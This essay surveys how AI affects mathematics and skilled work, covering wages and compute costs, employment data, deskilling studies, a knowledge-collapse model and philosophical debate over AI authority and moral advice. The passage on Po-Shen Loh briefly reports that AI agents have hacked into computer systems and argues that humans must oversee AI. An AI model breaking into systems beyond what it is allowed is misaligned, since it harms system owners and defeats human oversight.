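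His argument is weaker for teaching than for research. Students who can get explanations from AI may want fewer teachers. Ashvin Swaminathan, a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard whom Bessis quotes, has seen requests for tutoring and attendance at office hours fall sharply. A small budget is not safe from cuts either. Understanding AI mentions a recent White House report that used AI in mathematics as a case study to argue for moving money away from "legacy" research institutions.

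### Comparative advantage and the price of computing

Most intellectual work depends on someone paying for it in a market. Economists have an old argument that people will still have a place in that market even if AI does everything better. David Ricardo used it in 1817 to explain why two countries can both gain from trade even when one is more efficient at making everything.

Suppose a law office has two tasks, reviewing contracts and writing letters of advice. An AI system can review 20 contracts or write 4 letters in an hour. A lawyer can review 1 contract or write 1 letter. The system is faster at both, but its lead is much smaller for letters. Each works eight hours a day, and the office needs eight letters a day.

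- If the AI system works alone, it spends two hours on the letters and reviews 120 contracts in the other six.
- If the lawyer joins in and reviews contracts, the office completes 128.
- If the lawyer writes the letters, the system is free to review contracts all day, and the office completes 160.

The lawyer's help is worth five times as much when she writes letters as when she reviews contracts, even though the system writes letters four times as fast as she does. She has what economists call a comparative advantage in letters, because in the time each takes to write a letter, she could review only one contract and the system could review five.

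The example depends on the office having only eight hours of computing a day. If it can buy more, it has to compare the lawyer's pay with the price of computing. The system takes a quarter of an hour to write a letter, so if computing costs $200 an hour, each letter costs $50. An hour of the lawyer's time is then worth at most $50 to the office, because the system could produce the letter she writes in that hour for the same price. If the cost of a fixed AI task falls fourfold each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, the most the office would pay her falls to $12.50 an hour after one year and about $3 after two. She couldn't live on that, even though she would still have a comparative advantage in letters.

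For some tasks, the most anyone would pay a person is already very low. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro found a proof of Greene and McCoy's problem from First Proof's June round at a cost of $11, so nobody who wanted only a proof would now pay them more than that. However, their choice of the problem made the proof worth having.

The economist Pascual Restrepo worked out what this implies for a whole economy in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025). He assumes that computers can eventually do all economically valuable work and that the supply of computing keeps growing. In his model, machines end up doing all the bottleneck work, which is the work an economy needs more of to keep growing. People may keep some of the remaining work, but their wages approach the cost of the computing that would replace them, and labour's share of national income approaches zero.

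A falling labour share doesn't necessarily mean falling pay. If the economy grows a hundredfold while total wages triple, a labour share of 60% falls to 1.8%, but workers are still three times as well off as before. Pay depends on how scarce computing remains. Noah Smith argued in *Plentiful, High-Paying Jobs in the Age of AI* (2024) that wages could stay high because computing would always have some more valuable use than replacing a particular worker. In the law office, this would keep the price of an hour near $200, however many letters the machine could write. Responding to this line of thought, Matthew Barnett argued in *AGI Could Drive Wages Below Subsistence Level* (2025) that comparative advantage guarantees people something to trade, but not that they will earn enough from it to live on. Barnett is right about the logic. Smith's argument depends on computing staying scarce, so he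 could be right about the next several years if demand keeps outrunning supply.

Restrepo's limit doesn't apply where the customer wants a person. If a client wants a human lawyer beside her in court, or a university wants a mathematician who understands number theory, a machine is no substitute at any price. Such jobs could pay well if few people were able to do them, but competition would hold the pay down if millions who had lost other work could do them too.

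### What employment figures show so far

Klowden and Tao wrote in March that AI was already replacing skilled workers and that entry-level jobs were vanishing. The evidence is better for the second claim.

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen examined the payroll records of millions of American workers. They found that since late 2022, employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such fall. The fall was concentrated where AI mostly does the task itself rather than helping a person do it. Part of it could be explained by technology companies hiring too many people during the pandemic and then facing higher interest rates. The economists tried to allow for this by comparing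 workers within the same firms, and the difference remained.

In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in Denmark, in 11 occupations exposed to AI, to official records of pay and hours. Two years after the release of ChatGPT, they could rule out that chatbots had changed either by more than 1% on average. Workers who used chatbots reported saving about 3% of their time.

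The two studies are compatible because employers can stop hiring beginners long before they dismiss anyone, and beginners are a small part of the workforce. In early 2026, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at Anthropic, likewise found no systematic rise in unemployment among the American workers most exposed to AI, but tentative signs that employers were hiring fewer young people in exposed occupations. All three studies cover models much weaker than those released in the autumn of 2026, so they can't rule out a large effect now.

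In the American payroll records, the number of young people employed also changed much more than their pay did. Employers seem to have left the starting salary roughly where it was and hired fewer people, whereas in the simplest version of the comparative-advantage argument, the lawyer's pay falls until the office is willing to keep her.

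## How to keep human skill when AI does the work

Employers who stop hiring beginners save money now, but in ten years they will have fewer experienced workers to choose from. People who keep their jobs may become less skilled too if AI takes over the tasks that gave them practice. Both problems are forms of deskilling, which means losing an ability, or never acquiring it, because a machine does the work instead.

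People's results with AI can improve while their own ability declines, so good results are no evidence against deskilling. Researchers can test for it by measuring people without the tool, before and after a period of using it, and comparing them with similar people who never had it. Suppose radiologists use a program for a year, and their accuracy on scans they read unaided falls from 80% to 78%. Over the same year, similar radiologists without the program improve from 80% to 83%. The program has left its users five percentage points less accurate than they would have been, because they lost two points and missed a gain of three. Without the comparison group, a researcher would see only the two-point loss.

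### Studies of people working without the tool

The best-known study of experienced professionals measured their performance before and after AI was introduced, but had no comparison group. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues followed 19 doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI that points out growths while a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. In the three months before, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI.

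A fall of six points in three months is alarming, but deskilling may not fully explain it. Including 734 examinations with AI, the centres did 74% more examinations in the later period, and hurried doctors find fewer growths. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than without it a few months earlier. Either their skill had dropped so far that the AI couldn't make up for it, or the patients or working conditions had changed. Figures from centres that didn't adopt AI in those months would have helped settle the question.

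For *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned classes at a Turkish high school, with nearly a thousand students in all, to practise mathematics with only their books and notes, with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, or with a version that gave hints, prepared with teachers, instead of answers. Students with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than those with only books and notes, but 17% worse on the later exam, which everyone took without AI. Students with the hint-giving version did 127% better in practice than those with only books and notes, and about the same on the exam.

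Many students with the ordinary chatbot asked it for the answers, and they didn't realise they had learned less. Because the exam came straight after the practice, the trial shows that they failed to learn that day's material, not that they lost an older skill. GPT-4 also got about half of the practice problems wrong. A better model would mislead students less often, but it would make copying more tempting.

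Adults learning a trade can have the same problem. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 software developers complete a task with a programming library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant, which saved them hardly any time. On a quiz afterwards without AI, that half averaged 50% and the others averaged 67%. Developers who asked the assistant to explain things did much better on the quiz than those who had it write the code. However, the developers chose how to use it, so the more curious ones may have learned more anyway.

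*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) describes an experiment in which people wrote essays with a language model and later wrote one without it. They did worse on that one than people who had never used the model, and most had been unable to quote from the essays they had written with it. Kallel and El Louadi consider this weak evidence because the study was small and short.

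Other people have become better at working unaided. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents in *Generative AI at Work* (2025). An AI tool suggested replies. During its occasional breakdowns, agents who had used it still resolved problems faster than they had before they got it, especially if they had used it for a long time. They had probably learned good ways of handling complaints by reading each suggestion and deciding what to send.

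A well-designed AI tutor can also help. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), Gregory Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues taught 194 Harvard physics students one lesson in class and another through an AI tutor at home. Instructors had given the tutor worked solutions and told it to take students through them one step at a time. The typical student learned more than twice as much from the tutor. However, the students were tested right after the lessons. They were also unusually able, so a similar tutor might do less for a struggling fourteen-year-old.

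### How Go and chess players got better

The longest record of people learning from superhuman machines comes from Go. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Minkyu Shin, Jin Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. The researchers used the program KataGo to estimate how much each move raised or lowered the player's chance of winning, compared with the program's own choice. The quality of play had changed little for decades but rose after superhuman programs appeared. Players also departed from known sequences more often, and their new moves were better than earlier new moves had been.

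Tournament players can't consult a program, so these moves show what people can do unaided. There is no comparison group, since every professional could study with the programs. KataGo's ratings are also slightly biased, because players who memorise a similar program's usual openings will score well. Sukwoong Choi and colleagues found that professionals improved most in the early part of the game, where memory helps most. But they also made fewer serious mistakes, and a move that KataGo rates higher is usually better.

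In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut, Nenad Tomašev and colleagues tried to teach people what the chess program AlphaZero had learned and human players had not. They searched the program's internal calculations for patterns that affected its choice of moves, and kept those that were rare in human games and that they could teach to another program through examples. Four leading grandmasters then solved positions that illustrated these patterns, studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new positions of the same kind, on which all four did better. The study had only four players and no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or from easier positions. Still, it suggests that people can learn from an opaque system without an explanation in words, if someone chooses the examples well.

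Several things made this learning possible. A player can try a move, see within seconds how it changes the program's estimate, and then try another. The program corrects her attempt, whereas students in the Turkish school often used the chatbot instead of making one. She has to play the next tournament without the program, so it can help her win only through what she has learned. She also wants to play the game herself, so she doesn't mind that a machine plays it better. Chess is thriving, and Windows on Theory cites this in arguing that even people who do mathematics for fun or in competitions shouldn't reject AI completely.

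Most work lacks these conditions. A patient wants the doctor to find the adenoma and doesn't care whether the doctor could have found it alone. Unless someone tests the doctor without the AI, she has little to gain by keeping up the skill. Mathematics is somewhere in between. A student can use Lean to check immediately whether a step is valid, though not whether it was a good idea, and many mathematicians enjoy solving problems themselves. But no rule stops them from using AI to do their research, and a colleague who does may publish more.

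### The knowledge-collapse model

Deskilling could harm even people who never use AI, because much of what anyone knows comes from other people's efforts. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model this effect mathematically in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. In their model, a good decision needs both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as a patient's symptoms.

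1. A doctor works through a difficult case because she wants to help her patient. In doing so, she also learns a little about the disease, which other doctors can use.
2. She gains almost nothing from adding to what other doctors know, so she puts in less effort than would be best for everyone.
3. AI now gives her good advice about the patient. Her own effort is worth less to her, so she makes less of it.
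4. With less effort from every doctor, medicine gains less general knowledge. Meanwhile, old knowledge becomes outdated as diseases and treatments change.
5. General knowledge is what makes it useful to study a particular case. As it shrinks, doctors have even less reason to learn, and the cycle repeats.

The arithmetic shows which step matters most. Let X be the stock of general knowledge, E what this generation adds, and d the rate at which the world changes. In the model, the next generation's stock is given by

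1 ÷ X(next) = 1 ÷ (X + E) + d.

If the stock X is 5, effort E is 5 and d is 0.1, the next stock is also 5, so knowledge holds steady. If AI reduces E to 2 and it stays there, the stock shrinks to about 3.6 and then levels off. This 60% fall in effort reduces the stock by 28%, which is serious but not a collapse. The stock can collapse only if its decline leads people to keep reducing their effort.

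Whether general knowledge collapses depends on how strongly people respond when effort becomes less worthwhile. A 10% fall in the reward for extra effort reduces effort by 10% if this responsiveness, or elasticity, is 1, and by 41% if it is 5. Above an elasticity of 4, general knowledge can disappear entirely, either because it started too low or because AI advice became too accurate. Below 4, AI of a given accuracy leaves a smaller but stable stock of knowledge, though that stock shrinks towards zero as the AI's advice approaches perfection. Kallel and El Louadi leave out this last result when they stress that collapse requires a high elasticity.

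Nobody has measured this elasticity. Kallel and El Louadi expect it to be low in medicine, law and engineering, where licences, liability and reputation give people reasons to keep learning. They add that it probably varies widely between fields, but the model uses one value.

The model also assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge, which AlphaFold's 200 million protein structures contradict. Acemoglu and colleagues relax this assumption in an extension for fields where a machine can check its own results, such as games and formal proofs. In those fields, the stock of general knowledge never reaches zero, but more accurate advice still lowers it unless the AI's own discoveries make up for the loss. In mathematics, a 17-million-line proof adds a great deal of knowledge if people only need to know that the theorem is true, but much less if they need its methods.

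The model also assumes that people must supply the general knowledge themselves. In it, AI gives a doctor information about her patient, which she can't use unless she understands the disease. But a system with both kinds of knowledge could name the right drug. Cowen (2026), in *The mathematicians rebel against AI*, imagines that fewer economists will know the basic ideas of their subject, since anyone can get the right answer from AI. He finds this disturbing but expects enormous benefits for economics. Even if he is right about the benefits, the loss of that knowledge could be a problem when the economy changes, if AI depends on people to notice what has changed.

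In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that each generation in the model is identical and makes a single choice about effort, with no overlap between old and young. In real life, older people pass on what they know, which would slow a collapse and could prevent one if they also persuaded the young to learn. Teaching only those who were already interested wouldn't help for long.

The evidence so far supports only one step in the model. Questions on Stack Overflow, a public site where programmers help each other, fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, compared with similar sites that ChatGPT affected less. Programmers may be solving fewer problems for themselves, or they may be discussing those problems where researchers can't see. Kallel and El Louadi suggest a better test. If the model is right, AI's advice should eventually get worse in fields where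 people have stopped contributing.

Acemoglu and colleagues propose limiting the accuracy of AI advice, if necessary after a temporary ban that lets people rebuild the stock of knowledge. Some patients would get worse advice today so that others could get better advice later, and no company would degrade its product unless its competitors had to do the same. Their other proposal is easier to defend. The Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) explains that public forums, professional networks and open archives always help in the model, because they let more people benefit from what each person learns.

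The number theorist Michael Harris took *Knowledge Collapse* as the title of a 2026 essay in Boston Review, but his argument about mathematics starts more from money and values than from individual effort. He holds that technology companies see automating reasoning as the main hurdle to artificial general intelligence and see no commercial value in understanding. American mathematics lost 200 doctoral places to budget cuts this year, and he calculates that the market value of the companies and laboratories working on AI mathematics would pay for that many students a year for 500 years. The model leads to the same result because students lose interest in learning, while Harris describes students who want to learn and can't get a place. More funding would solve the shortage of places but not the loss of interest.

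### Does steering AI take the same skill as doing the work?

In *Why Do We Need Human Mathematicians Anymore?*, the mathematician Po-Shen Loh (2026) argues for preserving human expertise whether or not anyone enjoys it. He starts from the axiom that people should help humanity flourish. He observes that no species has ever handed control over its future to a much less capable one, so people can't expect a more capable AI to let them decide. Older software followed instructions that programmers had written, but nobody can read a neural network's intentions from its numbers, and AI agents have already hacked into computer systems. He therefore wants a human expert in charge wherever AI could do serious damage, from banking to drinking water.

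Loh concludes that there will be far more of these posts than experts to fill them, and that AI companies will have to slow down to a pace people can oversee, or disasters will force them to. On this view, mathematics needs a human community because people committed to humanity have to steer the research. If steering requires research-level skill, universities must keep training researchers even if AI proves every theorem.

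That last condition is doubtful, because steering consists of several jobs, one of which is choosing the aim. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, urges mathematicians to decide what they want to happen to their field instead of asking what will happen to it. Deciding which mathematics is worth doing takes a good knowledge of the subject, but not necessarily the ability to prove its hardest theorems, just as an editor can recognise a good novel without being able to write one.

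Another job is noticing mistakes, and the skill it takes depends on what the overseer can check. In Buzzard's example, Fermat's Last Theorem is typed wrongly into Lean, and someone who knows a little mathematics and Lean could catch the error without research-level skill. But if an AI system designs a new control program for a city's water supply, and no test can show that it is safe, an overseer might need as much skill as the designer. If the AI is far better than any engineer, even the best human expert may not have enough skill to find its mistakes.

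Someone who takes over when the machine fails needs to be able to do the work. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. They could still control the aircraft by hand reasonably well despite years of relying on automation, but they had more trouble keeping track of where they were without the computer and recognising when instruments had failed. This is worrying because those tasks depend on judgment, which an overseer needs.

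Loh's post compares AI to a car, which we can safely drive faster than we can run, but only as fast as we can steer. The comparison weakens the case that overseers need research-level skill, because a driver needn't be a good runner. A better argument for Loh is that people have usually learned to judge work by doing it. Universities have never trained mathematicians who could choose good questions and spot weak arguments without having struggled with proofs of their own. Until someone shows that this is possible, it would be reckless to stop teaching people to prove things. This argument supports keeping the training, but it doesn't show that anyone will pay for all the jobs Loh predicts.

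### Ways to train people, and what they cost

The simplest option is to keep teaching as before. In *Navigating the AI Crisis*, Aougab (2026) reports that some advisers tell graduate students to stop studying the old way and adapt completely to AI. He compares this to giving up teaching integration once the program Mathematica could do it. He advises students to keep reading the standard texts and struggling with exercises, alone and in groups, while also following what AI can do. The main drawback is the time this takes students. A student who spends three years learning to do what AI can already do may publish less than one who uses AI from the start, so departments have to stop penalising students for publishing less.

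Departments also need to find out who has learned something. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, want hiring and graduate education to rely more on talks, discussions, oral exams and mentoring, and less on papers. An oral exam measures unaided skill, as the deskilling test requires, but it takes more of examiners' time. Examining 200 students for 20 minutes each takes 67 hours, compared with 17 hours to mark their written work at five minutes each. Examiners may also treat nervous students unfairly. Moradifam (2026), in *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI*, suggests that AI might one day conduct such exams, which would save examiners time, but he leaves open whether it would be reliable enough.

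Moradifam also considers assignments that ask students to compare methods or find the flaw in an argument. These used to be harder to outsource than calculations, but he notes that AI is increasingly good at them too. Changing the task won't help for long if students still do it at home with AI, but requiring them to defend their answers in person would help.

Professionals can work without AI some of the time, but this may harm patients. If the difference between 25.3% and 22.4% in Poland reflects what AI adds, a clinic that examined one patient in ten without it would miss adenomas in about three more of every thousand patients it examined. Doctors could practise on recorded examinations instead, which wouldn't endanger anyone but would take time away from patients.

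Schools face the same choice when they decide whether to restrict AI. The Turkish trial supports keeping ordinary chatbots out of practice sessions, since students who had only books did better in the exam than those who practised with a chatbot. But the evidence doesn't support a ban on all AI. Students who used the hint-giving version did no worse than those with books, and the Harvard students learned more from an AI tutor than in class. Both tools required teachers to prepare material for each lesson, and a school that doesn't have the resources for this may reasonably prefer books to a chatbot that gives answers.

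A school ban doesn't stop pupils from using AI at home. Teachers can limit this by having pupils practise in class and read at home, though that takes lesson time. Moradifam points out that wealthier students could always pay tutors, and that AI makes similar help available to others. A strict ban could take that help away from the pupils with the fewest alternatives.

These trials lasted from a single lesson to a few sessions, so they can't show what a ban does over several years. A school district could find out by introducing its restrictions in stages, with a lottery to decide which schools start first. At the end of each year, every pupil would take the same exam without AI.

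## How to decide what people should still decide

A school district can use a lottery to learn how its restrictions on AI affect exam results, but it still has to decide how much those results matter compared with the help that some pupils lose. Elected bodies often make such decisions badly. If an AI system would make better ones, that may seem reason enough to let it decide.

Suppose a city divides $100 million a year among roads, buses, clinics and parks. For ten years, an AI system has drawn up a budget alongside the council's, and auditors have estimated how well each would meet the council's stated aims. They rated the system's budget higher in nine of the ten years. Even if the auditors are right, it isn't obvious that the city should let the system set the budget.

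### When knowing best gives a right to decide

The philosopher David Estlund argues in *Democratic Authority* (2007) that nobody gains a right to rule merely by knowing best. He calls the opposite view the expert/boss fallacy and replies, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He defines authority as the moral power to require people to do things by commanding them. A state has legitimacy, in his sense, if it may permissibly issue and enforce its commands because of the process that produced them.

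A doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, but most residents never consented to their city's authority, so the city's right to tax them needs another basis. Estlund thinks the justification has to be acceptable to everyone except people whose objections rest on crazy or vicious views, such as a belief that one race should rule the others. Other objections count even if they are mistaken. For example, even if the pope knows God's will, that doesn't entitle a state to coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine. Similarly, residents might be entitled to reject rule by the budget system even if they are wrong about how good it is.

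The economist Bryan Caplan pressed Estlund on this in an online debate. Estlund conceded in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006) that a majority bosses people as much as a panel of experts would. Caplan replied in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best" is a much better answer than "because there are more of us".

But Estlund argues that fairness alone doesn't justify democracy. If it did, a city could choose between two budgets by flipping a coin, since residents would be equal in having no influence over the outcome. People also want a procedure that is more likely than a coin flip to produce good decisions. Estlund compares democracy to a jury trial. A jailer who disagrees with a guilty verdict may not simply free the prisoner, because a fair trial has moral force even when its verdict is wrong. It has that force partly because trials tend to get the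 answer right. On this view, the council's budget can bind residents even in a year when the system's would have been better.

The strength of Estlund's argument depends on what people can reasonably reject. After ten years of audits, a resident can hardly reasonably deny that the system predicts burst water pipes better than the council's engineers. But she can still reasonably doubt that it strikes the right balance between clinics and parks, because the auditors took the council's aims as given. The argument is therefore much stronger against letting the system set the whole budget than against letting it schedule pipe replacements.

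Joseph Raz, from whom Zagzebski took the idea of preemption, asks in *The Problem of Authority* what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. He answers that authorities can provide a service. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) explains that the normal way to show that someone has authority over you is to show that you would act better on the reasons you already have by following their directives than by working out what to do for yourself. For example, a resident already has reason to pay her fair share towards safe roads. If the system can work out that share better than she can, she acts better on that reason by paying the amount it sets.

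Raz's test gives the system much less than a right to run the city, even though the test seems to favour the system. It applies person by person and subject by subject, so if a retired engineer judges bridges better than the system does, the system has no authority over her on that subject. *Authority and Expertise* adds that in a society with many different values, citizens often have reason to follow different experts, if they have reason to follow any. Raz also thinks that governments' authority rests largely on their ability to coordinate people. The council can get roads built with a mediocre budget because residents already pay the taxes it sets, but even a brilliant budget would get no roads built if nobody followed it. He accepts that on some matters it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide well. You should pick your own friends, for example, even if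 government psychologists might pick better ones.

Stephen Darwall objects that the test confuses good advice with authority. A client who ignores her financial adviser's good advice may be foolish, but the adviser has no standing to demand that she obey. The budget system seems similar to the adviser. Raz could answer that a city must care whether its water is safe, whereas the client doesn't have to care about getting richer. That would explain why someone must have authority over the water supply, but the council could hold that authority and take the system's advice.

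Raz also requires that people be able to know that an authority is legitimate. Placani criticises this condition in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that an AI far more capable than people would put the condition in doubt, because people might no longer be able to judge its performance. Residents can count potholes, for example, but they can't easily tell whether closing a nursery today will raise crime in twenty years. If only the system can estimate this, they can't check its estimate independently.

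### The threat of algocracy

Suppose the council keeps its authority but passes the system's budget unchanged every year. John Danaher (2016) warns about this kind of arrangement in *The Threat of Algocracy*. He uses "algocracy" to mean a system of government in which computer algorithms structure and limit the ways people can take part. He was thinking of ordinary software, such as programs that choose whose taxes to audit, rather than machines that seize power.

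Danaher argues that algorithms can threaten the legitimacy of public decisions while improving their results. He reasons that legitimate decisions require a procedure people can take part in and understand, and that growing reliance on algorithms limits both participation and understanding. He doesn't think it is enough for people to know a system's purpose. Taxpayers need to be able to examine and challenge the factors that lead to an audit, and hearing that the program is good at finding cheats doesn't help them much.

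He also doubts that governments should scrap these systems, which may catch more tax evaders and, with careful design, treat minorities more fairly than biased officials do. He considers several ways to keep people involved and finds problems with each. Human reviewers may not understand the system, and if only a few experts do, power passes to them. Drugs or implants that modestly improve people's thinking wouldn't be enough. Citizens who record what officials do would gain evidence but wouldn't learn how the algorithms work. Personal AI assistants would make people dependent on whoever builds them, and people might defer to the assistants instead.

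Personal AI assistants seemed rather futuristic in 2016 but are now ordinary. A resident can give the budget to a chatbot and ask why her bus route is closing. The chatbot may not identify the system's actual reason, but it can point her to a passenger count that she can check. If officials took the count while roadworks blocked her stop, she has a good objection without having to understand the whole budget. Danaher's worry still applies if the chatbot and the budget system run on the same model, since both may overlook the same mistake.

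*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) replies to Danaher that opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of duties and rights, and that algorithms don't seem to be bound by those duties as human rulers are. The budget system may have no such duties, but councillors still owe residents reasons for closing a bus route, and they can't escape that duty by pointing to the software.

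One could also reply that human government is opaque. Few residents read the council's budget, and a councillor may save a bus route for personal reasons she doesn't disclose. Danaher accepts that people already rely on experts to interpret public decisions, but he doesn't think this reliance is worth preserving if we can do better. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) argues that accuracy can't make up for opacity, but accepts that "credible substitutes" for accessible reasons might.

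Part of the solution may be to explain a system's aims and results rather than its algorithm. Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, argues that two common kinds of explanation leave people dependent on others. The first is publishing how the system works, which most people can't interpret. The second is telling someone what would have changed the outcome, for example that her bus route needed 40 more passengers a day. This tells her what the rule is, but not whether it is a good one. Pamuk wants explanations that help the public scrutinise decisions. For a budget, the council could publish the aims it gave the system, how heavily it weighted each one and what happened afterwards. Residents could dispute all of these without following the calculations.

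Their objections matter only if someone has the power to act on them. The philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as the absence of domination, so a person with a kind master is still unfree because the master could interfere whenever he liked. As Rost notes, even a perfectly benevolent AI ruler would dominate people who had no effective way to challenge it. The city should therefore check that it could still write a budget without the system. If it dismissed its budget staff five years ago, the council's vote is a formality, because rejecting the system's budget would leave the city without one.

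### Who decides what matters

So far the council has chosen the aims, but a system that is better at pursuing them might also be better at choosing them. Braverman denies this for mathematics. He argues that AI can help people explore what is worth studying, but that "a machine cannot decide what matters to *us*". He means this as a point of principle, not a prediction about the limits of future models.

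A machine might well predict what people will value better than they can. A film service may correctly predict that you will love a film you would never have picked, but the film will matter to you only if you watch it and care about it. Braverman is right in this sense, but people can still be heavily influenced. The philosopher Philipp Koralus, in a lecture for the University of Oxford's *Vice-Chancellor's Colloquium on AI*, cited an estimate that social media recommendations steer about 14 billion hours of human attention a day. People whose tastes a company has shaped still decide what matters to them, but they might have decided differently without that influence.

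Braverman concludes that mathematicians are entitled to change what they reward now that proofs are easy to produce. He writes that if someone invented alchemy and the price of gold collapsed, nobody would accuse the appraisers of unfairly changing their standards.

Critics see an old pattern called the AI effect, in which people stop treating an ability as a sign of intelligence once a machine has it. Chess is the usual example. Klowden and Tao add the Turing test, which a machine passes if people can't tell its conversation from a person's. They think language models have effectively passed it, and that it has lost its standing as a result. They suggest that the ability to explain and defend the thinking behind a proof or an artwork may still separate people from machines, but they ask whether people would change the standard again if AI gained that ability too.

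The alchemy example answers only part of this charge. If gold became plentiful, its price would fall, but it would still be a metal. Mathematicians can likewise reasonably value proofs less when proofs become plentiful. But "proving a famous conjecture takes no real mathematical ability" is a claim about what machines can do, not a judgment of value, and someone who believed the opposite until a machine proved one owes us an explanation. She may have a good one, as people arguably did when they stopped treating chess as a test of intelligence. We have more reason to believe her if she says in advance what would change her mind next time and applies her new standard to people as well.

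Collas (2026) argues in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* that the goal of mathematics is still what it always was, human understanding, and that theorems were a by-product. Thurston said much the same in 1994, so mathematicians didn't invent this view to save face. But universities hired people for their theorems all that time, so the profession has to change its practice even if its goal stays the same.

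In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, Guo (2026) proposes a standard that would automatically rise as AI tools improve. A referee judging a paper as human research would subtract everything that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if the author did it by hand, and give credit for what remains, such as choosing the problem or creating a new concept. This is a fair measure of what the author added that AI could not. However, a proof that earned someone a job in spring might earn no credit by autumn because a company had released a better model. Braverman wants to avoid this race, in which people have to keep ahead of machines for their work to count.

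These disagreements partly reflect different ideas of what progress is. In *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress*, the philosopher and mathematician Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2026) distinguishes two models. On the checklist model, mathematics advances mainly when someone solves another problem on people's fairly recent list of major problems. If AI clears the list faster than people can, people have little left to do except write the next one, and they might lose even that job if AI proposes better problems. On the generative encounter model, progress is open-ended, and for now its direction depends on a continuing negotiation over human purpose, desire and experience. People remain part of mathematics because what counts as progress depends on what they come to want from it.

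The second model seems closer to how pure mathematics works. Somebody had to find the distribution of the primes interesting before the Riemann hypothesis could appear on any list. But the checklist model suits people who only need an answer. An engineer who wants to know whether a bridge will sway in high winds would be happy to let a machine work it out. The checklist model also suits parts of the city's budget, such as the pipe schedule.

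### Could AI be better at moral judgment?

What matters to people can differ from what is right, as it did in societies that accepted slavery. Even if only we can decide what matters to us, AI might be a better judge of what is right.

Some experiments seem to suggest that AI is already better than people at moral judgment. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Eyal Aharoni and colleagues asked 299 American adults to compare students' moral evaluations with GPT-4's, without saying which were which. The participants rated GPT-4's as more virtuous, intelligent and trustworthy. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Danica Dillion and colleagues asked Americans to rate advice from GPT-4o and from "The Ethicist", a New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. They rated the model's advice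 as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

These ratings measure how good the advice seems to readers, which may depend on clear writing, a kind tone or agreement with what the reader already thought. Newer models may well score higher, but the scores would still measure the same thing. Advice can seem good even when it is wrong. In another experiment, reported in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl found that ChatGPT sometimes favoured sacrificing one person to save five and sometimes opposed it. At least some of this advice must have been wrong, but it swayed people in both directions, even when they knew that it came from a chatbot. Most believed they would have reached the same judgment without it.

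A more telling test would be to train a model only on texts written before 1700, when few writers condemned slavery outright, and see whether it concluded that slavery was wrong. If it did, it would have been right about something that most of its sources missed. But our own moral views would still be the standard for judging its answer, as the radiologists' verdicts were. The philosopher Sarah McGrath has raised this problem about human moral experts. We can check a weather forecaster against the weather, but we have no similarly independent way to check someone's moral judgment.

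Suppose a woman has good reason to think an AI system is wiser than she is. Her father has dementia, and every morning he asks where his wife is. She died last year. The daughter believes she should always tell him the truth, but the system advises her to comfort him and change the subject. In *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014), David Enoch argues that when other people will suffer for your moral mistakes, you shouldn't run a greater risk of wronging them just so you can make up your own mind. If she told him the truth, her father would grieve every morning, which is a strong reason to follow the advice.

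Other philosophers think she would lose something important by deferring. Alison Hills argued in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) that we should aim to understand why an act is right, not only know that it is. A daughter who has only a verdict won't know what to do when her father asks whether she is hiding something. Robert Howell imagined an app called Google Morals that answers every moral question correctly. People who obeyed it would do the right thing but wouldn't become kind or honest by doing so. Koralus has a similar worry about "autocomplete for life", in which AI makes people better at reaching their goals while their judgments stop being their own.

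The daughter can avoid much of this loss by asking the system for its reasons. It might point out that her father grieves as if for the first time whenever he hears the news. If this convinces her, she no longer has to defer. Otherwise, how far she should defer depends on her grounds for thinking the system wiser, and at present most people's best grounds are that its advice sounds good. It is usually safer to let such a system talk her out of something she was about to do than to let it talk her into something she finds cruel.

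### Separating facts, means and ends

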